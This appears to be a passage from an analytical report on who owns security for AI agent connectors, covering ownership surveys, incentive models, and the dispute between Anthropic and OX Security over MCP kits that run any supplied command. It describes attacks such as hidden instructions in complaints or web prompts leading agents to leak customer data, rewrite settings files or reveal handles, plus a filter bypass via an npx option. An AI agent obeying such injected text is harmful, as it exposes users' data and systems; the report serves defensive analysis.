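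In the first question, 77% of respondents named one team, and only 9%, about 20 people, reported no clear owner. If security is in charge at one company and IT at another, the answers are split but both companies have an owner. The figures don't support the claim in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* that at most companies "nobody knows", which goes further than Baron's heading for these results, "No Single Team Owns AI Agent Identity and Access".

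Strata Identity, which sells identity software, made the same mistake with another survey. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 285 IT and security professionals for Strata in September and October 2025. Strata wrote that ownership was split between security teams (39%), IT departments (32%) and new AI security functions (13%), "with no clear accountability", but 84% of respondents had named one of these functions.

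It is also uncertain which team leads most often. In Baron's survey, security was seven percentage points ahead of development or engineering, but the margin of error on that difference would be about nine points even if the 228 respondents were a random sample.

### Who answers for AI security as a whole

In the summer of 2026, Zeltser and Yu surveyed more than 300 security professionals for their *AI Security Decisions Report*. They asked who was primarily accountable for decisions about securing AI, which is a broader question than who owns connector security. In the results that Zeltser published in September, the chief information security officer (CISO) or central security leadership was accountable at fewer than half of the organisations. About a quarter of respondents reported no primary owner, with one in eight saying that several leaders shared accountability and another one in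 eight saying that their organisation had not settled it.

Zeltser and Yu also asked which AI assets had dedicated controls, meaning protection set up specifically for that asset. The orchestration layer, which connects a model to tools and data, was among the three least likely to have them, along with the credentials that agents use and the data that passes through agents as they work. This is the closest the survey comes to covering connectors, because the *AI Defense Matrix*, the grid behind the survey, lists a plugin allowlist as one protection for the orchestration layer. Assets without dedicated controls may still be protected, since respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had. But agents' credentials and the data passing through agents were also the assets respondents most often named as their biggest worry.

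Organisations that had not decided who was accountable were about twice as likely as those with an accountable CISO to have no dedicated control for any AI asset. That comparison relies on only about 40 people in the undecided group. It also doesn't show that appointing an owner improves controls, since a company that has barely started with AI may well have neither.

In other surveys, the CISO has a much smaller role. The professional association ISACA polled more than 3,400 people in security and other digital jobs. In the results, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don’t Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack* reported in March 2026, 28% said board-level executives were responsible for managing AI, 18% said the chief information or technology officer, and only 13% said the CISO. A fifth did not know who was accountable.

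The CISO's share also depends on company size. The research firm IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search asked which executive was accountable for AI governance, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* reported the answers in October 2026. The CISO was accountable at 26% of companies with revenue under $1 billion but only 7% of those with $10 billion or more, where a chief AI officer was the most common answer (22%). In each size group, 14% to 19% of companies had no single accountable executive. However, 65% of the largest companies had a head of AI security, usually someone who also held another leadership post. A large company can therefore have one person in charge of AI security while another is accountable for AI governance, which also covers matters such as ethics and permitted uses.

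The security team looks far more important when the question is about protecting AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports that security teams led this work at 53% of organisations, based on a Google-funded survey of 300 IT and security professionals in the summer of 2025.

A 2026 survey by Fastly, which sells web infrastructure and security, asked about breaches of every kind. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 73% of organisations considered the CISO ultimately accountable for a breach, but only 43% said ownership was clear and another 43% said it was not. Both findings can be true because IT operations helped manage incidents at 69% of the organisations and cybersecurity teams at 64%. Staff may know which executive must explain a breach to the board without knowing who should cancel a stolen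 token.

Fastly also found that half of "AI-first" organisations lacked clear accountability structures, compared with 23% of the others. Heavy use of AI may make responsibilities harder to define, or companies that adopt AI quickly may be less careful about defining them in general. Infosecurity Magazine's article omits the sample size and Fastly's definition of "AI-first", so the comparison is hard to evaluate.

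### Owners for individual agents

A company can put one team in charge of AI agents and still have many agents without a defined owner. In September and November 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 445 IT and security professionals, with funding from Zenity, which sells security software for agents. Only 15% said that more than three-quarters of their organisation's agents had a defined owner, according to the resulting report, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). The most common answer, from 34%, was between 26% and 50%.

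This may be the most telling result, because when something goes wrong, someone has to cancel a particular credential or remove a particular connector. At the customer-service company, the platform team would probably count as the assistant's owner in a survey, even if the team had never heard of the database connector.

Some agents have no owner because the people in charge don't know they exist. In another Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey, which Token Security paid for, 82% of organisations had unknown agents on their systems, and only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. An agent that nobody retires may keep its credentials long after the person who built it changes jobs.

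Non-human identities, the accounts and credentials that programs use, have similar problems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026) reports a survey of 383 IT and security professionals from August and September 2025. Oasis Security, which sells software to manage these identities, paid for the survey. Of the respondents, 51% named a lack of clear ownership or accountability as one of their most significant pain points, and the same share named excessive access. The survey also found that 78% of organisations had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities, and more than 16% did not track when new ones appeared.

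### The survey that asked about MCP

Stacklok, which sells a platform for running MCP servers, surveyed 300 senior technical leaders in December 2025. They were split equally between software, retail and financial services, were mostly in the United States, and all had a large say in their organisation's AI spending. One question was "Who primarily manages security and compliance for your MCP deployment?" (Stacklok, *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026*, 2026).

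| Answer | All three industries | Software | Financial services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security team | 38% | 37% | 43% |
| AI or data platform team | 28% | 32% | 32% |
| Engineering team | 20% | 23% | 10% |
| Business application team | 13% | 4% | 14% |
| Shared, with no primary owner | 1% | 3% | 0% |

The figures for banks and similar firms come from Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Financial Services 2026* (2026). Because the three groups were the same size, the retail results can be estimated from the others. About a fifth of retailers left MCP security to a business application team, compared with 4% of software companies.

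Although 99% of respondents named a team, this is weak evidence that organisations have settled who owns connectors. The published answers include no "don't know" or "not decided yet" and already add up to 100%, so respondents who were unsure apparently had to pick a team. Also, 29% of the organisations were still planning or evaluating their use of MCP and another 30% were running pilots, so many respondents were probably describing who was supposed to manage security later.

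The respondents also had limited knowledge of MCP. In Stacklok's profile of them, 39% had a basic understanding but no hands-on experience, and only 11% were building MCP servers or using them in production. None worked in a security team, so those who named the security team were assigning the job to colleagues, who might have answered differently.

Even when an organisation named a team, that team could not always see what the connectors were doing. Only 55% of the organisations used audit logging and monitoring on their MCP servers. Without those records, a team would struggle to find out which connector had sent a customer's details to a stranger.

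### Why the figures range from 1% to 51%

| Survey | Who took part | Subject of the question | Share with no clear owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacklok, December 2025 | 300 technical leaders | Who manages MCP security | 1% |
| Baron, for Aembit, January 2026 | 228 IT and security professionals | Who decides agents' access | 9% |
| Same survey | Same people | Who is responsible after an unwanted action | 15% unsure, 9% shared |
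| IANS and Artico Search, published October 2026 | Companies in three size groups | Which executive is accountable for AI governance | 14–19% |
| ISACA, published March 2026 | Over 3,400 security and digital professionals | Who is accountable for AI applications | 20% did not know |
| Zeltser and Yu, summer 2026 | Over 300 security professionals | Who is accountable for AI security decisions | About 25%, half of them shared |
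| Fastly, 2026 | Organisations; number not reported | Whether ownership is clear when a breach happens | 43% said it was not |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Oasis, August and September 2025 | 383 IT and security professionals | Worst problems with machine accounts | 51% |

Much of the difference comes from the kind of question, because respondents usually name a team when they have to choose one and report some problems when they have to list them. *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges* reports both results from the same group of respondents to Strata's survey, in which 84% named a function that owned agent identity and 43% listed ownership and accountability gaps among the problems they had met. A security manager could easily give both answers if the security team is officially in charge but has to chase other departments to find out who runs what.

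The surveys also cover different subjects. A chief AI officer who decides whether the company may use an assistant has little to do with the token for one employee's mailbox. In Baron's survey, 63% of respondents agreed that different teams in their organisation describe agents inconsistently, so one person may have answered about a coding assistant and another about a scheduled script that calls a model.

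The safest conclusion is that large companies with plans for MCP usually expect some team to manage its security, but no one kind of team has the job at most of them. None of these surveys measured how many individual connectors have an owner. Zenity's result for agents suggests that the share could be low. It might be higher for connectors than for agents, because a platform team can approve all connectors centrally even if different departments build the agents. It might also be lower, if the people who look after agents have never checked which connectors those agents use.

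### Who answers, and who pays

These surveys probably miss many of the people who connect AI systems to company data. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed IT and security professionals. In *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions*, Zeltser invited anyone whose job included securing AI to take an anonymous survey and pass it on to a peer with influence over such decisions. A company where nobody has that job is unlikely to appear in the results, which would make ownership look clearer than it is. But people frustrated by unclear ownership may be more likely to respond, so it is hard to tell whether the results overstate or understate the problem.

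Seniority may also affect what people report. In 2026, the security training organisation SANS asked leaders and practitioners an identically worded question, and 50% of leaders reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. SANS treats the gap as a real difference in perception. That is plausible, but with only 57 leaders and 536 practitioners, chance alone could produce a gap almost as large. The two groups may also have worked for different organisations.

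Vendors paid for most of the surveys on agents and machine accounts. Aembit, Zenity, Oasis and Strata each helped write the questionnaire for the survey they funded, while the Cloud Security Alliance's analysts handled the data. There is no sign that anyone changed the numbers. The vendors' influence is more likely to be in the choice of questions and in the summaries, such as Strata's claim that ownership was unclear. Oasis's chief executive, for instance, responded to the results by recommending clear ownership, written policies and the kind of automation Oasis sells.

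IANS (2026) and Artico Search surveyed 113 CISOs in April and May 2026, and IANS presents the results as an alternative to vendors' data. Among CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years, 74% reported clearly defined ownership of AI governance, compared with 40% of pessimists. IANS concludes that companies should establish clear ownership. This seems sensible, although a CISO at a well-run company may be optimistic for many other reasons. Artico Search also has a commercial interest, since it recruits the security executives companies might hire to take on that ownership.

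## Why does ownership stay unclear?

A connector can end up without an owner even when every team at a company does its job. The company in the customer-service example reviews its own code, manages staff accounts, runs the assistant centrally and checks its suppliers. Both connectors still went into use without an owner.

### Work that falls between four teams

Each of those four checks starts with a particular event, and adding the connector triggered none of them. The application security team looks for flaws when the company's developers release software, but an outside programmer wrote the database connector. The identity team handles employees' accounts, but a developer requested the API key directly from the database provider. The platform team approves changes to the assistant, but the developer only edited a settings file. Supplier review begins with a contract, which a free open-source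 program doesn't have.

Stephen Vintz, co-chief executive of the security company Tenable, describes a similar split for AI in general in ITPro's *Tenable co-CEO Stephen Vintz says enterprises need to get serious*. Data scientists own the models, another team owns the production pipeline, a product team owns the integration and the legal department owns compliance. Security staff come last and have to protect systems they did not design and do not fully control. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* adds that after a breach, one team may own the flaw, another the affected machines and a third the response.

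These descriptions come from executives, and some evidence suggests that internal boundaries are not the main cause. If they were, large companies should lack an owner more often, because they have more departments. But Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports that small, midsize and large companies were about equally likely to lack a single accountable executive. This is only a rough test, because just 73 of the respondents worked at the largest companies, and an executive in charge of AI governance may not know that the database connector exists.

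### A connector made with one click

The employee created the email connection by approving a consent page. Nobody had to buy anything or file a request, so no other team had a reason to notice. The employee may be the only person who knows about the connection, and probably doesn't think of it as something to look after. The Vercel employee who gave Context.ai "Allow All" permissions was in a similar position.

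*Beyond the Protocol* (2025), a study of attacks on MCP, included interviews and a user study. Even participants with security experience knew little about the risks from connector settings and tool descriptions, and 45% were willing to use agents with MCP for sensitive data such as personal notes and code. About 80% thought the platforms that list connectors should act as gatekeepers, but the researchers' experiment showed that these platforms often can't check new servers thoroughly. Users may therefore assume a platform has checked a server when the platform leaves that to them. The researchers also think people probably approve every prompt when an agent calls dozens of tools within minutes, but they did not measure this.

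According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), developers also often leave security to the model, through vaguely worded instructions, or to users who can't fully judge the risk.

But one click is enough only if the company allows it. Vercel's administrators could have blocked unapproved apps, and the employer in the example could require an administrator to approve every mailbox connection. The consent page lets an employee add a connector without anyone becoming its owner. Companies probably allow this partly because restricting it would give the platform team a queue of requests, while most of the benefit would go to other people.

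### Borrowed accounts

Suppose one customer's details are emailed to a stranger. The mail provider's log shows the employee as the sender, and the database log shows a query made with the shared key, which is on every staff computer. Neither log shows whether the employee or the model chose the recipient. Until someone works that out, the company can't tell whether to train the employee, change the assistant's settings or repair the connector, and someone different is responsible for each.

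Baron asked respondents how an agent's identity usually appears when it acts, and allowed several answers. The most common was an application's account (52%), followed by a shared service account (43%), the agent's own identity (36%) and a human user's identity (31%). Another 12% were unsure.

In the same survey, only 32% of respondents could tell agents' actions from people's "very clearly". The other 68% have been described as unable to tell them apart clearly, but they include people who could do it fairly well. And 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it, although only 25% agreed strongly. Attribution therefore seems to be uncertain more often than impossible, but it can still take time. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 79% of the 600 CISOs surveyed by the security company Trellix said AI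 made incidents involving insiders slower and more complicated to investigate.

Companies let agents use existing accounts partly because it saves work. Among Baron's respondents who could estimate how long it takes to set up and maintain sign-in for a typical agent, about three-quarters said a day or more. An existing account is ready immediately, but the agent gets all of that account's permissions. Just over half of the respondents said agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system.

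*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other government agencies, describes how an attacker could use this. In its invented scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's permissions. The logs look legitimate because a trusted account did everything. The stolen Drift tokens gave real attackers a similar advantage.

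Borrowed accounts hide who acted, but a shared account can still have a named owner, and the host's record of tool calls can fill the gaps in the other logs if someone keeps it. Borrowed accounts therefore explain confusion after an incident better than they explain why nobody looked after the connector beforehand.

### Who pays for a repair, and who benefits

In 2001, Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that insecurity comes at least as much from bad incentives as from bad technology. His main example was fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered waves of fraud. American banks had much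 less fraud and spent less on security, because they used the money more effectively. Anderson concluded that trouble is likely when the party that can protect a system is not the one that suffers if it fails.

The same thing can happen between teams. Suppose the platform team could replace the shared database key with short-lived tokens. The work would cost $40,000 and remove a 10% chance of a breach costing $900,000, an expected loss of $90,000. The platform, customer-service and security teams would each bear $30,000 of that expected loss.

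| Who decides | Expected loss avoided by whoever decides | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three teams | 30 | 40 | −10, so it doesn't pay |
| The three teams together | 90 | 40 | +50, so they pay |
| The platform team, if it bears the whole loss | 90 | 40 | +50, so it pays |
| The security team, if it bears the whole loss but can remove only a third of the risk | 30 | 40 | −10, so it doesn't pay |

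No team will pay for the repair on its own, though together they would gain 50 from it. Charging the whole loss to the platform team solves the problem, but charging it to the security team doesn't if all that team can do for 40 is add a filter that stops a third of the attacks. The security team is right not to add the filter, because it isn't worth 40 to the company either. And with the security team charged for the loss, the platform team loses nothing in a breach, so it has even less reason to make the repair. The security team could offer to pay for the repair, if it has the budget and the platform team agrees.

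SC Media's *The CISO Doesn't Own the Outcome* says many chief information security officers (CISOs) answer for decisions that product owners, developers and purchasing committees make, and that the arrangement becomes "a liability shield for everyone else." In the Trellix survey, 92% of CISOs said their accountability for insider incidents had grown that year, and 69% worried about their own liability.

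Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives the general version of the problem. Let P be the probability that the system works, which depends on everyone's effort. A team that gains v if the system works, and pays c for each unit of effort x, chooses x to make this as large as possible:

v × P − c × x

The team stops when one more unit of effort costs as much as the team gains from it, or v × P′ = c, where P′ is the increase in P from that unit. The best stopping point for the company is (v₁ + v₂ + v₃) × P′ = c, which includes the other teams' gains, so each team stops too early.

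When the teams' efforts simply add up, the team with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, even if another team could do it at lower cost. Varian's remedy is to make the team that can reduce the risk at the lowest cost pay for the other teams' losses. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding people as backup can make a system less reliable, because each person relies on the others. In the example, the employee might approve a tool call assuming the platform team has vetted the connector, while the platform team counts on the employee to catch anything strange.

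In other cases, an attacker needs only one gap, so security depends on the least careful team. Even if the platform team issues perfect tokens, a developer could still upload the old key to GitHub before anyone cancels it. Varian calls this the weakest-link case. No team gains by being more careful than the least careful one, and making one team pay for every failure is generally not enough. A standard of care works better, with a team paying only if it fell short of the standard. Connectors have some features of this case and some of the case where teams' efforts add up, so Varian's model doesn't give a ready-made answer for them.

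Anderson's comparison is good evidence that liability changes behaviour, although it covers banks in a few countries that also differ in other ways. Varian had teams of programmers and system administrators in mind, but the paper is a model without data. It also leaves out the manager, who can order the platform team to make the repair. To do so, the manager would have to know that the repair costs 40 and saves 90, and nobody is likely to have estimated either number for a connector that isn't on any list. The incentive explanation is probably the most useful of the five because it explains why the gap persists after people have noticed it.

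### Behaviour settled only at run time

An ordinary program that copies complaints into a spreadsheet does the same thing every night, so whoever approves it knows what it will do. With an agent, the platform team approves a list of tools, and the model decides later how to combine them. "List complaints" and "create draft" are both reasonable tools. But if a complaint containing malicious instructions leads the model to put other customers' records into a draft, the database connector and the email connector have each worked as intended. Even if each connector had an owner, neither owner would clearly be responsible for the combination.

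The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, and that a permission checked only at startup may be out of date by the time an agent uses it. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and one of those partners, lists "accountability gaps" among the risks that come from agents' autonomy and their links to other systems. The timing makes this worse because, as the security company Netskope (2026) points out, agents change records and create accounts through calls that finish before any human reviews them. In Baron's survey, 53% of respondents said their organisation required a human to approve or review high-impact agent actions, but only 32% said it ran checks on those actions as they happened.

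However, unpredictable behaviour doesn't usually prevent ownership. A manager answers for employees without knowing what each of them will do tomorrow. The limits of an agent's access are also fixed in advance, and someone can be responsible for them. For example, an agent with a read-only key can't delete anything, however it combines its tools. Unpredictability explains fairly well why combinations of connectors have no owner, but it does little to explain why a single connector has none.

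### The objection that none of this is new

Companies have struggled for decades with service accounts, which programs use to sign in, and with software that staff install without permission. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that long-standing security practices apply to recent breaches, even though these may feel new because AI was involved. The six agencies largely agree. They describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and advise organisations to protect them within their existing security frameworks instead of creating a separate discipline.

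Confusion about responsibility isn't specific to AI. Security Magazine reported a survey on cybersecurity incidents in general, in which 46% of organisations were unclear about who was ultimately responsible and 36% had clearly defined roles. The 46% figure is close to the 43% in Fastly's 2026 survey who said ownership was unclear when a breach happens.

The objection is mostly right. A ten-year-old script with a database password in it also belongs to no single team, runs on a borrowed account, and costs one department money to fix for the benefit of others. But an AI agent can take instructions from a customer's complaint, which the script can't. And anyone can click "approve", whereas the employee in the example couldn't have written the script. The agencies add that rules designed for people don't always carry over to autonomous agents, and that agents are harder to secure than traditional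 systems. Although the problem is old, half of the respondents in the Oasis-funded survey still named unclear ownership as one of their worst problems with machine accounts.

### Divided ownership and weak security

Having several owners may do no harm if each knows what they own. Baron writes that spreading control over agents among teams is not in itself a sign of immaturity, though it can lead to uneven practices. SC Media goes further and argues for dividing ownership by decision, so that one named role decides whether to accept a risk and another must fix a known flaw by a deadline. On this view, every decision needs an owner, and a company with one overall owner can still have decisions that nobody owns.

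Software researchers have studied for years whether code has more faults when many people work on it, a related question, and their results conflict. *A Mosaic of Perspectives* (2025) describes a Microsoft study by Bird and colleagues in which parts of Windows Vista and Windows 7 failed more often when they had many minor contributors, who each made under 5% of the changes. It also cites work in which faulty code more often came from a single developer, and concludes that the link remains unclear. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024) repeated the test on nine projects at a company called Brightsquid. The number of minor contributors was only weakly related to bugs, but stronger ownership went with fewer failures, with an average correlation of −0.63, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

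For security flaws, the evidence leans towards focused ownership. *Code Ownership* (2024) cites a study by Meneely and colleagues that linked changes by less-focused developers to more security errors. *Exploring the Relationship Between Ownership and Contribution Alignment and Code Technical Debt* (2023) cites another, by Meneely and Williams, in which code had more vulnerabilities when developers from separate groups had worked on it. However, all of these studies measure who wrote the code, not who is responsible for it. The database connector in the example has a single author but no owner at the company that uses it.

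### Missing accountability and missing controls

Zeltser and Yu found that dedicated controls were missing about twice as often where accountability was unsettled. This is the closest thing to a test of whether unclear ownership weakens AI security. Zeltser takes it to mean that many of the undecided organisations haven't yet made a deliberate decision about securing AI.

The ratio is very uncertain because the undecided group has only about 40 people. Suppose 12 of those 40 had no dedicated control, compared with 21 of 140 respondents with an accountable CISO. The rates would be 30% and 15%, a ratio of two, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.1 to 3.7, so the true difference could be trivial or very large. The same person also answered both questions, and someone who doesn't know who is accountable may not know about the controls either.

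A bigger difficulty is that general immaturity could cause both problems. Naming an owner wouldn't immediately give a new AI programme the staff or money to add controls. The IANS and Artico Search survey of 113 CISOs suggests that such factors are closely linked. Okoone's *Better AI security today does not guarantee confidence about tomorrow* describes how CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk differed from those who were pessimistic.

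| Condition at the CISO's company | Optimists | Pessimists | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of AI governance is clearly defined | 74% | 40% | 34 |
| Senior leaders have a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% | 32 |
| Security team is fully staffed | 41% | 9% | 32 |
| Security team uses AI effectively | 70% | 38% | 32 |
| CISO controls the AI security budget | 81% | 50% | 31 |

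The gap for clear ownership is almost the same as the gaps for the other four conditions, so ownership doesn't stand out as the most important. All five answers could reflect how well the company runs its security. In the same survey, CISOs with mature AI security programmes rated their current AI risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.8 for those with immature ones (Security Today, 2026).

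Fastly's *Global Security Research Report*, a survey of 2,000 IT decision makers, gives an average recovery time after security incidents of 6.8 months for "AI-first" companies and 3.9 months for others. The AI-first companies were also more likely to lack clear accountability, but that may not be why they recovered more slowly, since they may have had more new systems to repair.

Buying a dedicated control could also lead a company to name an owner, since it has to put someone in charge of the control. The free-riding model would predict Zeltser and Yu's finding, but the same pattern would appear if young AI programmes lack most things at once. Separating the two explanations would require comparing companies with similar budgets and experience, or following the same companies before and after they named an owner.

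## Where does a software maker's responsibility end and a customer's begin?

Even if the customer-service company gave every connector an owner, that owner would still depend on code that only other companies can change. Those companies disagree about how much of the code's security is their job. The best-documented disagreement is between Anthropic and the security company OX Security over MCP's official development kits, which are libraries of code that developers use to build hosts and connectors.

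### How a settings entry becomes a command

To start a local connector, the host gives the kit the name of a program and its arguments, the words that tell the program what to do. For the database connector, these might be "python" and the name of the connector's file. The kit starts the program and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (STDIO), the channels that programs on one computer use to pass text to each other.

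The kit doesn't check that the program is a connector before running it. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* gives the example of "rm", a command that deletes files. The kit reports an error because "rm" can't respond using MCP, but by then the command has already run. This is hard to avoid, since the kit can only find out whether a program supports MCP by running it.

This is safe if the developer wrote the command, but dangerous if a stranger can supply it. OX found the problem in GPT Researcher, a tool that let users set up their own local connectors and ran whatever command they entered. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX first suspected LangChain, a popular framework that GPT Researcher used, then traced the behaviour to the MCP kits. LangChain and Anthropic both said the behaviour was expected.

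OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published in April 2026, sorts the attacks into four groups.

| Affected products | How a stranger's command gets in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications for building AI systems | A settings page accepts commands from visitors | LangFlow, owned by IBM, gave a session token to anyone who asked |
| Applications that filter commands | A permitted program runs a forbidden command from its arguments | Flowise |
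| Code editors | Text that the AI system reads leads it to change the settings file | Windsurf |
| Connector directories | A developer installs an entry with a harmful command in it | Nine of 11 directories published OX's harmless test entry |

OX also ran commands on six live services. One of them, Letta AI, offered only remote connectors on its settings page, but its server still accepted local ones. OX signed in, altered a request on its way to the server, and got its command to run.

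OX counted more than 7,000 servers that anyone could reach over the internet. Its estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances also includes installations on private networks. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* describes that estimate as an extrapolation from the 7,000. The estimate is almost 29 times the number OX found, so it depends heavily on how typical those servers were. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, wrongly puts the number of public servers at more than 200,000.

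Even the 7,000 servers may not all be open to strangers, because some of the affected products require a sign-in. The third number, 150 million downloads, is the least informative, since one build server can download the same package many times a day. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, the four main MCP kits had close to half a billion downloads a month by July 2026.

### Anthropic's case

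Anthropic says that the kit is meant to start local programs, that the user approves the change, and that developers have to check the input.

There is strong evidence that this behavior is intended. The security firm Cantina quotes the MCP specification, under which the client launches a local server as a subprocess, and maintainers' notes from March 2026 that read "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, argues that the fault lies with hosts that pass untrusted settings to the kit. OX's own table of vulnerabilities fits that view, because it lists ten products built on MCP and none of the official kits. But OX objects that the default is unsafe, which can be true even if the function works as intended.

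The claim about approval is weaker. Anthropic told OX that the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change", which describes a code editor whose agent edits a settings file. OX considered five editors vulnerable, and Windsurf was the only one it could exploit without any action by the user beyond copying a prompt from the attacker's website. Windsurf changed its settings file without showing the user what would change, then started the new program immediately. The claim doesn't apply to LangFlow, because the attacker submits the command and no one else has a chance to refuse it.

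Approval also depends on what the user sees. Since 2025, an MCP rule has required hosts with one-click installation of local connectors to show the exact command, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for the user to agree. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), the proposal behind the rule, acknowledges that users may still approve malicious commands. On den.dev, Delimarsky writes that there are "a million ways to conceal a command". Even if nothing is concealed, a customer service employee could hardly judge whether a command is safe.

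The rule doesn't cover a settings file that an agent edits or a colleague shares. Host makers themselves have to protect those files. Cursor, for example, responded to an earlier attack by stopping its agent from changing such files without approval.

Anthropic's best argument is that the application should check the input, because it can usually determine whether a developer or a stranger wrote the text, and the kit can't. LiteLLM, a gateway between a company's applications and its AI models and connectors, shows how a developer can do this. Its feature for testing a connector before saving it used to let any user with a valid key run any command. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, the corrected version accepts only seven programs, including Python and npx, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages. It also checks connectors saved before the change and limits the test feature to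 administrators.

The list of seven programs offers little protection on its own because it restricts only the program's name, and Python will run any code passed to it as an argument. Flowise had a similar list and also removed special characters, but OX bypassed both measures in one step with an npx option that runs another command. LiteLLM's restriction to administrators is therefore probably the more useful part of its fix.

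### OX's case

OX argues that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover the danger, and that one change in the kits would protect them all.

There is good evidence that developers miss the danger. OX Security made more than 30 disclosures, and Flowise got its filter wrong even though its developers knew about the risk. When OX published its table, only three of the ten products listed had a patch. But these numbers don't include the products that OX tested and found safe, so they can't show what share of developers make the mistake.

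MCP's security guidance warns that local connectors can run arbitrary code, and Anthropic could point to that warning in reply. But the guidance is separate from the code, and the kit gives no warning when a developer passes it a user's text. Someone who copies a working example from a framework's instructions may never read the guidance.

The claim that one change would protect everyone is much harder to defend. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists four proposals, all of which Anthropic declined. Three concern the kits:

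- run only commands from a fixed list, or manifest
- block high-risk programs by default
- require developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before they use arguments that can change.

Blocking programs by name has the same weakness as Flowise's filter, since a permitted program can run a forbidden one. A manifest of complete commands would be safer. For example, the user would choose "customer database" from a menu, and the application would look up the exact program and arguments. But LangFlow and LiteLLM let people add connectors that the developers have never heard of, so both products would need a way to run commands that aren't in the manifest.

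OX's version of dangerous mode is a single setting in the code, "allow_unsafe_command_execution". LangFlow's developers would have to switch it on to keep their feature, and the attack would then work as before. The setting would mainly warn developers who hadn't realised that their application could run arbitrary commands. It would also give security reviewers a phrase to search for.

The protection also wouldn't be instant, because each project would have to adopt the new kit. When version 2 of the official Python kit came out, Real Python (2026) advised developers who weren't ready to stay on version 1, which still receives security fixes. Developers would have a similar reason to delay any change that broke their applications. The outside experts who sided with OX didn't all think the fix would be simple. Kevin Curran, a cybersecurity professor, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Systemic Flaw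 in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*) that the research exposed "a shocking gap". Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that the refusal to patch suggested a fix might break the way MCP works.

Anthropic is right that application developers are best placed to check the input, but that doesn't excuse the missing warning. Adding a dangerous-mode setting would take the kit's maintainers little work and prevent some accidental exposure, though developers would still need their own checks. It is unclear whether Anthropic could have made the change alone. OX describes MCP as "maintained by Anthropic", but Anthropic had donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation four months before OX published its report.

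### What has changed since April

Written policies now divide the duties more clearly. ITPro reported that Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO connectors and to say that developers are responsible for securing their code. The Model Context Protocol security policy states that the kit's local transport "is not a sandbox", meaning it does not isolate the program it starts. A company that wants a connector to run with reduced rights has to enforce the limits itself.

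The kits still start whatever program they are given. The July 2026 revision didn't limit these commands, and version 2 of the Python kit still launches local connectors as subprocesses. The Model Context Protocol roadmap, last updated on 16 November, doesn't list such a limit for the next release, due in March 2027. It does include a plan for local connectors to use the web's message format over STDIO, but this wouldn't restrict which programs a host may start. Isolation for local connectors is one of the topics of the project's security group, so the group may still propose something.

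In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw of this kind, in LiteLLM's test feature, to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack (The Hacker News, 2026). Attackers normally needed a valid LiteLLM key to use it, but the security firm Horizon3.ai showed that a second flaw, in a web framework called Starlette, could remove that requirement. It is unknown who the attackers were, how many systems they tried, or whether they used the second flaw.

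LiteLLM had released a fix in April, so the systems still at risk in June were presumably ones whose operators hadn't installed it. If the customer-service company routed its tool calls through LiteLLM, its platform team couldn't easily have found or repaired the flaw, but it could have installed the new version and replaced the keys stored in the gateway. It might have had little time, because attackers had exploited another LiteLLM flaw within 36 hours of its becoming public.

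### Did the July revision shift the work to developers?

Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revised MCP specification "shifts enforcement from the protocol to your endpoints and developers." An endpoint here is a computer that runs a host or a connector. Kale's main reason is that the revision removes sessions, which used to link a series of requests to the same connector.

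A connector that needs to keep information between requests now returns a handle, a string that works like a ticket number. For example, the email connector could return a handle with a new draft, and the model would include it in a later call to add an attachment. The Model Context Protocol maintainers think this works better than a hidden session because the model can read the handle and pass it from one tool to another. But the handle is then part of the conversation, and an instruction hidden in a complaint could get the model to reveal it.
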